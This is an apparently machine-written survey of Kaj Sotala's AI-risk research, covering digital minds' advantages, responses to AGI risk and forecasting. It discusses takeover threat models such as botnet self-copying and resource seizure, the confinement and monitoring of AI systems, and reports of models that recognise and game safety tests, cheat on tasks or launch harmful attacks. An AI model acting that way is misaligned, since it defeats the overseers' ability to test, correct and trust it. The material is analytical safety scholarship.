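# Kaj Sotala's research on AI risk, digital minds and human values

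## Kaj Sotala's career and his case that digital minds could outperform humans

Kaj Sotala is a Finnish researcher and writer. His academic papers, most of which appeared between 2012 and 2019, cover the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, minds that run on computers, and what human values are. He did much of this work for two small non-profit institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded the first, the Singularity Institute, in the United States in 2000. It came to focus on keeping smarter-than-human AI from doing harm, and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The second, the Foundational Research Institute, was a European group that looked for ways to prevent large-scale suffering in the long-term future. It is now called the Center on Long-Term Risk.

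Sotala's publication list, *Academic Papers*, includes talks on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that performs at or above human level across many domains, including new ones) in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010. He expanded the Munich talk into *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). MIRI's copy of that paper lists him as a MIRI research associate, which must mean the Singularity Institute, since it was renamed MIRI a year later. By 2013, when MIRI issued his survey of responses to AGI risk, he was a former MIRI researcher. He completed a master's degree in computer science at the University of Helsinki in 2015, and in 2016 he was a MIRI research associate again. That September, *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) listed him as a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute with a MIRI email address. He therefore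 seems to have left MIRI and returned in a looser role while his main post was elsewhere. On his profile at the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, he describes his work for both institutes as past. He now makes his living as an emotion coach and Substack writer.

The 2012 paper is about what a mind would gain by running on a computer. Sotala calls such a mind a digital mind, whether it is an AGI or an upload (a hypothetical mind that was once human and now runs as software). The term implies nothing about consciousness. He measures minds by their optimization power, an agent's overall ability to achieve its goals, which depends on allies and resources as well as intelligence. An advantage is anything that could help digital minds gain more optimization power than humans have. The danger he considers would arise only if digital minds together outmatched humanity and had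 goals very different from humanity's. Sotala argues that digital minds could outmatch humanity, but on the question of goals he mostly relies on earlier work by Yudkowsky and others, who held that only a narrow subset of possible goals would turn out well for people.

### Hardware

Unlike a brain, a computer can be upgraded. Once a machine has enough processing power and memory to match a human brain, anything more is surplus. Nobody knew how much was enough. Sotala cites estimates of 10^18 to 10^25 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) for an upload, which has to reproduce the brain's workings in detail. The numerical estimates he cites for an AGI are far lower, from 10^11 to 10^14, because its designers may use any algorithm that works.

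The simplest gain is serial speed, the rate at which a machine carries out one step after another. A mind with twice the serial power might think twice as many thoughts in the same time, and even a 10% edge is worth more than an extra month every year. Sotala connects this to the speed explosion, a scenario in which digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them, and design the next generation sooner. If each generation doubles their speed and takes two years of their own experienced time, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on by the calendar, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Sotala notes that a bottleneck such as the time needed to build the machines would prevent this. If construction always took six months, for instance, growth would settle into steady doubling at intervals of no less than six months, which is still very fast.

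Computers in 2012 were gaining mostly in parallel power, however, by adding processors that work side by side. That helps less than one might expect. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel on n processors, Amdahl's law gives

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 95% of a program can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it a little under 20 times as fast, and a million still leave it under 20, because the remaining 5% has to run in sequence. Sotala counters with the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that in practice people give bigger machines bigger problems, and that the parallel part is what grows. This confused a reader of the draft, *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, which Sotala had posted on the forum LessWrong. Another reader explained that a huge dataset provides enough work to share among many processors,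 while a small one soon runs out, and Sotala confirmed that this was what he meant. He thought extra parallel power might work like a larger working memory for a mind, with more trains of thought going at once.

The same formula applies to automation, with f as the share of a job that machines take over and n as how much faster they do it. Sotala's later survey with Roman Yampolskiy includes an example in which the human share of AI research falls from 50% to 1%. If the machines' part takes no time, research runs twice as fast as all-human work at the 50% stage and 100 times as fast at the 1% stage, a 50-fold increase. If the machines are only 100 times faster than people, the speedup at the 1% stage drops from 100 times to about 50, because their 99% of the work takes roughly as long as the remaining human 1%.

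Factors other than human labor can also hold research back. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI has sped up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers speed up will also buy more computing power for their experiments. In one of his models, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so a hundredfold increase in research labor with no extra computing power yields only about a thirteenfold speedup. The exponents are assumptions, but reaching the survey's factor of 100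 would require experiments to become as plentiful as researchers.

### Self-improvement

A mind with access to its own source code could change how it thinks. Sotala describes a trial-and-error method that requires little theory: the mind would make thousands of copies of itself, modify each one differently, test them over a long period, and delete those that didn't improve. A mind that understood its own architecture could instead predict what a change would do. This may be easier for an AGI than for an upload, because an AGI's builders can design it to be easy to understand and it could read its own design documents, while an upload would copy any features of the brain that neuroscience hasn't explained.

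In recursive self-improvement, each change makes the mind better at finding further changes. In Sotala's example, an AGI improves its pattern recognition, notices inefficiencies in itself that it had missed, fixes them, and uses the freed processing time to look for more. He grants that humans have done something similar through technology and social organization, but without changing the core of the brain.

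He claims that better algorithms have sometimes mattered more than better hardware. His evidence is a report by US presidential science advisers on a production-planning benchmark, where performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000. The benchmark covers only one kind of optimization problem, which is very different from a mind.

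The evidence from 2026 is more directly relevant, and it favors Sotala. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also credited better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations in total to train, according to company figures discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there pointed out that the largest models could still have used more. Kaplan still ranks computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

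"Algorithms" is a broad term in these statements, though. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the published recipes and public text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the split may be different at full scale. Davidson (2026) adds in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs, so some of the progress credited to software is due to hardware. He expects this to slow self-improvement only slightly.

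Who finds the improvements also matters for Sotala's argument, because software can improve enormously without AI doing the improving. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The test is narrow because it covers only one technique, but it targets the step that recursive self-improvement depends on.

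Sotala's other examples of self-improvement are more speculative. A mind might design new mental modules, which are parts specialized for one kind of information, such as human vision. One possibility, taken from Yudkowsky, is a "codic cortex" that perceives program code directly. It would recognize two differently written programs for the Fibonacci numbers as the same, much as people see a blue object as blue under yellow or red light. The most valuable module would be one that was good at designing other modules.

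A digital mind might also edit its own motivation. Uploads could avoid fatigue by deleting a tired copy and restarting from a rested snapshot, and an AGI might never need boredom at all. Sotala warns that such a mind might wirehead, altering itself so that its goals seem achieved when they are not, and then have no wish to repair the damage. Even a less drastic edit could leave it worse at pursuing its original goals.

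### Co-operation

People take two or three decades to raise and train, while a digital mind can copy itself with only more hardware, which it could buy, earn or steal. Sotala estimates that a single mind that hijacked home computers could run 12,000 copies of itself, and he calls this relatively conservative.

Sotala's calculation starts with Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to science. Its 290,000 active clients reached about 10^15 FLOPS, or roughly 3.4 × 10^9 each. Sotala supposes that future personal computers will be 100 times as powerful, at 3.4 × 10^11 FLOPS each. He then multiplies this by 350,000, the number of machines in the largest reported botnet (a network of computers under an attacker's control), for a total of about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOPS. At 10^13 FLOPS per mind, that would be enough for about 12,000 minds.

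Only the Folding@home figures are measurements, and volunteers' computers may not resemble an attacker's victims. The hundredfold improvement is a guess about the future. The botnet size comes from the top of a disputed range, and with a few thousand machines, the limit that another study suggested, the number of copies falls to about a hundred. The 10^13 figure is the guess that affects the result most. The AGI estimates that Sotala cites elsewhere in the paper would give anything from 1,200 copies to 1.2 million, while running a single upload in real time would take more than eight such botnets, even at the low end of the range for uploads. Sotala also does not mention that, at 12,000 copies, each mind would be spread over 29 home computers, and communication delays over the internet could slow it badly.

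Theft may be unnecessary. Sotala draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that owners would keep copying a useful mind until one more copy's wage barely covered the cost of its hardware. Each copy would be poor, but together the copies would control a great deal of wealth if they could act as a group.

Large groups of people find it hard to co-operate. The economist Mancur Olson showed that when everyone benefits from a common good whether or not they helped to provide it, each member has a reason to leave the effort to others. Copies built without self-interest and with one shared goal would not have this problem, and they would not need police or contracts to make them co-operate. Uploads would inherit self-interest from the humans they came from, but Sotala thinks they might still co-operate this well if each copy accepted its own deletion as long as others survived. He doubts that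 uploads who co-operated only as well as ordinary humans would gain from copying themselves, since it might just lower their wages.

Sotala went further in "Coalescing Minds", a 2012 paper with Harri Valpola. They considered an "exocortex" as one way a person might become an upload. This implant would connect to the brain and gradually take over the work of the cortex. They suggested that minds on computers might join and exchange thoughts directly, or merge into one. In the advantages paper, Sotala treats this as an extreme form of co-operation.

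Even without merging, digital minds might communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech allows, and copies would misunderstand each other less because they share the same concepts. If skills turn out to be separable, one mind could learn a skill and share it with all the others as a module.

### Human handicaps

The last group of advantages comes from human weaknesses that a digital mind might lack. Sotala traces some of these to limited computing power. When people are asked how much a company will grow over five years, they tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far, without noticing the switch. Other errors come from treating every mind as human. People do this even when explicitly told not to, so they may badly mispredict an AGI. The AGI might also mispredict them at first, but if it can easily modify itself, people's knowledge of it will keep going out of date.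 Sotala also discusses the proposal that evolution shaped human beliefs to be socially useful, for example by making people overconfident so that others would ally with them. A mind free of that pressure could be "immensely more effective" at finding true theories.

An upload would have to edit such biases out, while an AGI "might never have the biases in the first place". The 2026 evidence goes against the second possibility. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and grades their work by the standard it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% in the first round. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The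 models relied on their first attempts and favored their own output over better human work.

That looks a lot like the self-serving judgment Sotala hoped machines would escape. The cause may be different, since no ancestral group rewarded these models for bluster. But they learned from human writing and then from human approval, and they could have picked up the habit from either. His argument better fits an AGI that engineers write from first principles, and the leading systems of 2026 were not built that way. Machines are not automatically free of bias, though someone may train it out or a future model may correct it in itself.

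### What decides the outcome

Nearly everything in the paper depends on two questions that Sotala leaves open. The first is how hardware will grow. Faster hardware strengthens most of the advantages, but timing also matters. If the software for a digital mind arrives late, the world may already have far more computing power than the program needs, a situation known as a hardware overhang. The first AGI could then run very fast, or in very many copies, from the start. Algorithmic progress of the kind Kaplan reports has a similar effect, because it reduces the computing power a model needs and so leaves existing data centers with more to spare. Sotala cites a physicist's estimate that a one-kilogram computer of ordinary matter could in principle perform 10^40 operations per second, so even if hardware progress paused, a stalemate between humans and digital minds might last only until the next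 breakthrough.

The other question is how easily minds can be modified. If general intelligence rests on a compact theory, a mind that understood the theory could redesign itself quickly. But intelligence may instead be a collection of specialized tricks, or behavior that nobody can derive from the parts that produce it. Improving a mind would then require searching through many variants, which is slower. This would weaken the advantages of self-redesign, perfect co-operation and skill transfer, but not copyability, since a mind can be copied without being understood.

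In a 2010 paper, Bach argued that corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would make them stronger without changing the kind of world people live in. Sotala replies that organizations have only a few of the advantages on his list. They can gain parallel processing power by adding people, but they cannot make anyone think faster. Peer review corrects some biases, while groupthink adds others. Organizations also cannot design new mental modules or copy their best employee, and as they grow they become less efficient and easier for internal interest groups to capture.

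This is a good answer to the claim that a company is already a kind of superintelligence, but a weaker one to Bach's prediction, because the organizations he had in mind would own the AGIs. A firm staffed by copies of one tireless mind would have most of the advantages Sotala describes and would still be a firm. Whether that is a change of degree or of kind depends on whether the people at the top still control it, which the paper does not address.

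Sotala closes by discussing the hard takeoff, the scenario that dominated the debate in 2012, in which an AGI rises to dominance too fast for people to react. He accepts that planners should prepare for one, since it leaves the least time, but he thinks arguments about its likelihood distract from slower dangers. Digital minds might stay weak for years until a breakthrough in hardware or software suddenly strengthened them, or rival coalitions might hold each other in check until something upset the balance. These cases require only that a safe arrangement fails to last, without a speed explosion or recursive self-improvement. Sotala returned to them in his later work on how AI could cause a catastrophe.

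## The survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk

While Sotala was studying what digital minds might be able to do, he was also collecting proposals for keeping them from doing harm. In November 2012 he posted *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* on LessWrong, co-written with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. They gave readers a week to comment. They wrote that they had met nobody who knew all of the proposals, and that they hadn't known them all themselves.

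MIRI published the finished survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, in 2013 as an 82-page technical report by Sotala and Yampolskiy with more than 250 references. Sotala wrote on his website that he had done "the vast majority of it" and was prouder of it than of any other paper he had written. The journal Physica Scripta published a version online in December 2014, in a volume dated 2015, and a revised text became two book chapters in 2017. The journal version (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) does not take account of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out after they had written the paper.

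In 2018, Everitt, Lea and Hutter of the Australian National University reviewed the field again in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. They called the earlier survey "extensive" and referred readers to it for work on public policy, but added that the field had grown significantly since. They organized their own review mostly around technical problems that machine-learning researchers could work on, such as how to specify a goal or correct a faulty agent.

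### Why AGI might be catastrophic

Sotala and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic risk as a risk of serious worldwide harm with ten million or more deaths. Their argument that AGI poses such a risk starts with employers, who automate a job when a machine does it more cheaply, faster or with fewer errors. The software of the time needed extensive re-engineering for each new task. An AGI could learn many jobs without it, so employers would have more reason to automate. Even if AGIs started out as obedient tools, they would make more and more of the decisions, and people would come to depend on them and find them increasingly hard to replace.

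Power could also pass to AGIs suddenly, through a hardware overhang or another route to a hard takeoff. This could happen even after years of a soft takeoff, in which AGI develops slowly enough for people to keep correcting it.

None of this is dangerous unless powerful AGIs behave badly. To explain why they might, the survey cites the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. More resources let an agent do more to achieve its goal, and it can't pursue the goal at all if someone switches it off. Even an AGI with a harmless-looking goal and no hatred of people might therefore copy itself, break into other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

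The last step of the argument is that the obvious remedy, giving the AGI human values, is very hard. According to the complexity of value thesis, people care about so many things that no moral theory yet proposed captures them all. A machine told to satisfy as many preferences as possible, for example, might alter people's brains so that they wanted only what was easy to supply. Yudkowsky added that value is fragile, meaning that an AGI with most human values could still produce an unacceptable world. If it valued everything people do except novelty, it might fill a solar system with minds that repeat one highly satisfying experience forever.

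The fragility claim is the less secure of the two. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that cultures and generations have held very different values, so a small core might be enough, though nobody knows exactly what belongs in it. The novelty example also assumes an AGI that pursues its goal to the extreme and that nobody can stop. Everitt and colleagues observe that the worst side effects seem to come from such extreme optimization, and cite designs meant to avoid it. If those designs work and can compete with other designs, leaving out one value might do limited damage.

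Even a perfect design for safe AGI would not be enough if only some developers used it, because others could still release AGIs that don't respect human values. Competition might favor those AGIs, since an AGI with no concern for people has more options. Sotala and Yampolskiy call this a "frequently forgotten point" and conclude that a complete proposal must either make nearly all AGIs safe or stop the unsafe ones from doing considerable harm. Many of the proposals they review would do neither, even if they worked as intended.

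### The proposals and the verdicts

The survey has three groups of proposals. Societal proposals are about what governments, researchers and the public should do. External constraints limit an AGI from outside, while internal constraints make it safe through its design, including its goals. The last two groups overlap. For example, an AGI could be designed with a motivational weakness, such as a goal so easy to satisfy that the AGI gains little by seizing more resources, to help people control it from outside.

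| Proposal | Group | Chief objection | Verdict of Sotala and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Societal | Requires confidence in at least one doubtful proposition | Unreasonable |
| Integrate AGIs with society | Societal | Only safe AGIs could enforce the rules | Work on safe AGI first |
| Regulate research | Societal | Needs worldwide co-operation, and AGI projects are easy to hide | Support it, though the best method is unclear |
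| Enhance humans | Societal | AGI may come before uploads and would eventually outperform them | Could buy time |
| Relinquish AGI | Societal | Nobody has ever permanently given up so general a technology | Not viable |
| Confinement | External | Fails against an AGI far more intelligent than its guards | A first line of defence, not to be relied on against a superhuman system |
| Oracle AI, which only answers questions | Internal | Owners have strong reasons to let it act | A stepping stone |
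| Value learning | Internal | May be intractable or impossible to formalize | The most reliable long-term approach, if it can work |
| Reinforcement learning | Internal | Fails once the AGI can control its surroundings against people's will | Unworkable |
| Human-like AGI | Internal | Small departures from the human brain might change its values | Less reliable than value learning, perhaps easier |
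| Formal verification | Internal | "Respects human values" is very hard to state as a theorem | Very important to attempt |
| Motivational weaknesses | Internal | An arms race would push developers to remove them | Worth studying, not enough alone |

For the medium term, they favor regulation, human enhancement, confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses, mostly as ways to gain time or help a cautious team. They think that in the long run people will need AGIs that are safe even when free to act, and they regard funding research on such AGIs as the primary solution.

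### Four ways to justify doing nothing

Anyone who ignores AGI risk completely, Sotala and Yampolskiy argue, must confidently believe at least one of these propositions:

1. AGI is very remote.
2. AGI would pose no major risk even if someone built it.
3. Very little effective work is possible yet.
4. It would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity.

Sotala and Yampolskiy answer the first argument by pointing out that experts disagree widely about when AGI will come and have a poor record of predicting it. That is a reason to doubt any confident forecast, including that AGI is far away.

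Defenders of the second proposition argued that AGI would be no worse than other technologies, that the most intelligent people have not consistently gained the most authority, or that machines would have no motive to act against humans. The last claim conflicts with Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine a motive to gather resources. As for intelligence, an AGI might not need to be much smarter than a person to gain power if it could copy itself and co-ordinate the copies.

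Safety research does not have to wait for a finished AGI, which makes the third proposition less plausible. Early work could show that whole classes of design are unsafe, and this knowledge is most useful before companies have invested heavily in those designs.

Two writers had defended letting machines replace humanity. Eric Dietrich thought humans were so cruel to other species and to each other that machines with only humanity's good side could replace them without loss. Hugo de Garis thought the fate of one planet was trivial on a cosmic scale and that more intelligent successors would be an improvement. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that intelligence is not the same as value, since very intelligent successors might lack humor, love or even consciousness. They add that people should be able to improve whatever needs improving in humanity without dying.

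Each reply is reasonable on its own, but the logic has a gap, because a person could doubt all four propositions and still be confident that at least one is true. If each independently had an even chance of being true, the chance that all four were false would be (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. That person could decide to do nothing without being sure of any one proposition.

The survey compares AGI risk with asteroid impacts. Even at a high estimate of one civilization-threatening impact per hundred thousand years, the chance of one in the next century is no more than about 0.1%, and people still consider the problem worth studying. A 6% chance that AGI is near enough, dangerous, tractable and worth preventing is about sixty times as large. The comparison supports doing some research, which is enough to argue against doing nothing, but it doesn't show how much to spend.

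### Why integration already needs safe AGIs

The economist Robin Hanson, whose work on copied minds Sotala had used in 2012, thought that humans could worry less about what AGIs want if both gained from upholding the same laws. Societies let old people keep their savings after they stop working, even though the young could band together and take the money. AGIs that respected property rights might let humanity retire in the same way.

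Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that trade protects anyone who has no power. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from exchange even if one of them is better at everything, but the weaker party's share may be too small to live on. They cite the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of working horses in Britain, whose number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924 as engines replaced them. The horses could have stayed employed at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. The stronger party might also get rid of its trading partner and use the space for a better one, a possibility the principle leaves out. Even an AGI that scrupulously respected property could repeatedly talk people into ruinous bargains.

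Somebody therefore has to enforce rules that protect people. Good treatment will not make every AGI adopt human values, because an AGI can understand those values without sharing them, much as people understand opponents they disagree with. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between understanding and behaviour in a current model. It frequently launched attacks even in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attacks would harm real people. An AGI might also hide the wrong goals and behave well throughout its upbringing.

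Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that safe design should come before integration. Even in a soft takeoff, AGIs would eventually be too powerful for humans or simpler AI to police. Only other AGIs could police them, and those would have to share human values, or they might side with the offenders. So integration can't work until someone knows how to build safe AGIs. It also fails in a hard takeoff, because a few AGIs take control before any gradual process can finish, while the right safe design might still lead to a good outcome.

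Sotala and Yampolskiy are right that integrating AGIs into society depends on the AGIs being safe, but it doesn't follow that laws and institutions can wait. They argue that one safe AGI is not enough if others are unsafe, so something has to spread the safe design or stop its competitors. One candidate they discuss is an "AGI Nanny", a somewhat superhuman AGI that would guard the world until people were ready for a more advanced one. They aren't sure its goals would be any easier to specify than those of an AGI without such limits. Without such a guardian, the job falls to governments and treaties, which take years to build.

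### Why they preferred value learning

If human values are too complex to write down, an AGI might learn them instead. In the version proposed by Daniel Dewey, it starts with many candidate utility functions, each a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are, and a probability that each one describes what people want. It updates the probabilities as it observes people, and chooses the action a with the highest value of

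Σ P(U | evidence) × E[U | a]

where the sum runs over all the candidates U, and E[U | a] is the score that U would be expected to give if the AGI did a.

To see how this helps with fragility, suppose an AGI assigns a 90% probability to the theory that people value only pleasure and 10% to the theory that they also need novelty. Endless identical bliss scores 100 on the first theory and −1,000 on the second, for a weighted average of −10. A varied life scores 50 on both, so the AGI chooses it even though it thinks novelty probably doesn't matter. But the method protects only values that the AGI considers possible. If none of its theories included novelty, it would choose bliss, which would score 100 against 50 for the varied life.

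People are also hard to model because their desires change over time and contradict each other, and several competing systems in the brain seem to drive their choices. They also have desires about their desires, like an addict who wants a drug and wants not to want it. An AGI that copied what people chose would miss such desires.

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which he defined as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished we were. The AGI would correct people's factual mistakes, work out how their values would develop as they reflected and grew up together, and act where their wishes agreed. Sotala and Yampolskiy prefer value learning to other ways of programming an ethical theory into a machine because, unlike Asimov's laws of robotics and classical utilitarianism, it takes into account whether people would have endorsed an action had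 they known its consequences. A strict utilitarian AGI could achieve its goal by rewiring everyone for constant pleasure.

Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss several difficulties with having an AGI extrapolate human values. On one reading, the AGI would have to model everyone on Earth and how they would influence each other as they grew wiser, which might take an impossible amount of computing. It would also have to behave safely before it had finished learning. And there may be several reasonable ways to extrapolate values, with no objective grounds for choosing among them. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt suggested that AGIs and people work out the answer together, which would need less computing, but a hard takeoff could end that process early.

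Later work sharpened one of these difficulties. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer who assumes nothing about how a person is irrational can learn nothing about what that person wants. If someone keeps buying lottery tickets, they may love gambling or misjudge the odds, and an observer cannot tell which from the purchases alone. A value learner therefore needs a theory of human error before it starts. The preference for value learning rests mainly on its rivals' failure to handle complex values, and nobody had shown that a value learner could be built.

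### How the verdicts have held up

In the survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy correctly predicted that owners of Oracle AIs, which only answer questions, would turn them into agents because agents are more useful. By 2026, developers were increasingly deploying agents that carry out long tasks with growing autonomy. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes this shift and a common safeguard, in which one leading AI agent watches another's actions and written reasoning. The institute found that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The survey discusses the same safeguard as "AGI enforcement", along with the objection that the watchers must be safe too.

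The survey's verdict on reinforcement learning is harder to judge. In this method, an agent learns by trial and error to do whatever brings the most reward. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that people must ensure the agent is rewarded only when human goals are met, and that this arrangement lasts only as long as people can enforce it. They also object more broadly to methods that train good behavior without specifying an ethical theory, because an AGI may behave correctly in tests for reasons quite unlike a human's, and so behave very differently elsewhere.

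Developers used reinforcement learning anyway. In 2018 Everitt and colleagues called it the most promising framework for developing AGI, while listing many ways its goals could go wrong. Companies now typically train a language model to predict text first, and then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check. It is hard to tell from published figures how much of the training uses each method. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) lists reinforcement learning environments among the sources of about 481 million transcripts the company searched, but the total also includes evaluations and other logs.

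Training on people's preferences also blurs the survey's distinction between value learning and reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues describe a method in which people compare short clips of an agent's behavior, a program learns from their choices what to reward, and the agent trains on those rewards. This is a simple form of value learning, but it captures what raters approve of when they watch the clips, which may be very different from what they would want on reflection.

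The worry about tests has become more pressing because models now often recognize them. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's internal investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more aware of their own situation than its other recent models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

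A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring an effect, because it looks for signs inside the model that awareness of a test affected what it chose. cheema notes that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached the threshold for this, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse.

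In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, sometimes with an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

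At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. This differs from peralice's result, but the two may be compatible, since peralice's line also hinted at what the test measured.

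Test results can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is. Sotala and Yampolskiy were right that good behavior in tests guarantees little about behavior elsewhere, and UK AISI states that developers still cannot guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Calling reinforcement learning "unworkable" was too strong if it meant that the method could not produce useful and mostly well-behaved systems. The claim remains untested for AGIs that can overpower the people who control their rewards.

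Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation but thought it unlikely in the near future, because mainstream academics did not take AGI seriously as a threat. They were right for several years, and in 2018 Everitt and colleagues wrote that public policy on AGI could be said not to exist. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025 the act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, and its preamble mentions problems with controlling models. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

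The survey's narrower prediction, that rules for AI applications would probably not extend to basic research on AGI, has held up better. The European act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. Neither law binds developers worldwide, and Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a single country's refusal to co-operate might be enough for a catastrophe.

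## Work at the Foundational Research Institute on how AI could cause catastrophe

Sotala's papers from the Foundational Research Institute are about how powerful AI could become and how it could cause a catastrophe. He writes little in them about when AGI might arrive. In earlier work at MIRI, he had already concluded that nobody's prediction of that date deserves much trust.

### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

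In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Sotala and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from publications since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, in which case at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong by 25 years or more. Just over a third of the predictions (34 of 95) gave a date 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy, so the data did not support a popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death.

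Armstrong and Sotala thought the poor forecasts were due to the nature of the task. People become reliable judges when they get quick feedback on their guesses, but nobody forecasting AGI had ever seen an AGI built. They also distinguished routine work, or "grind", from insight. A manager can estimate how long a large amount of routine work will take, but nobody in 2012 could say when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. If AGI needs new ideas, its date is at least as hard to predict, because nobody knows what those ideas are.

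They also mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date, where the label "expert authority" mostly meant an expert's unexplained intuition. Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts.

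When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by type of forecaster, 54% of those from AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead. The groups are small, but the results don't suggest that everyone was guessing in the same way.

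Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in his own post. He argued that the general conclusion still holds, because experts disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and the psychology of expertise gives reasons to expect this. The cluster at 16 to 25 years also remains, since it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. But this shows only that experts forecast badly, and they could still be less wrong than other people.

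In 2014 Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published a longer study, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. It reused the dataset and added five case studies, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field and Omohundro's argument that most AIs would share certain aims. The researchers concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than unaided judgment.

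Forecasters now get much more feedback because new models and test results appear every few weeks, but they still make large errors. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, revisited predictions for 2026 made on January 14. Within about a month, the software engineering predictions felt "much too conservative".

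### How far AI could exceed people

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala asked how much more capable than humans AI could become, and how easily. Some critics had argued that extra intelligence soon stops helping because the world is too unpredictable. For example, small errors in a weather model grow until the forecast is useless, and forecasting further ahead can take exponentially more measurements. Sotala accepted that such limits exist but saw no reason to think humans were close to them.

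Sotala treated intelligence as the ability to learn, from as little data as possible, which actions will best achieve a goal. This let him use research on human experts, whose skill he divided into pattern recognition and mental simulation.

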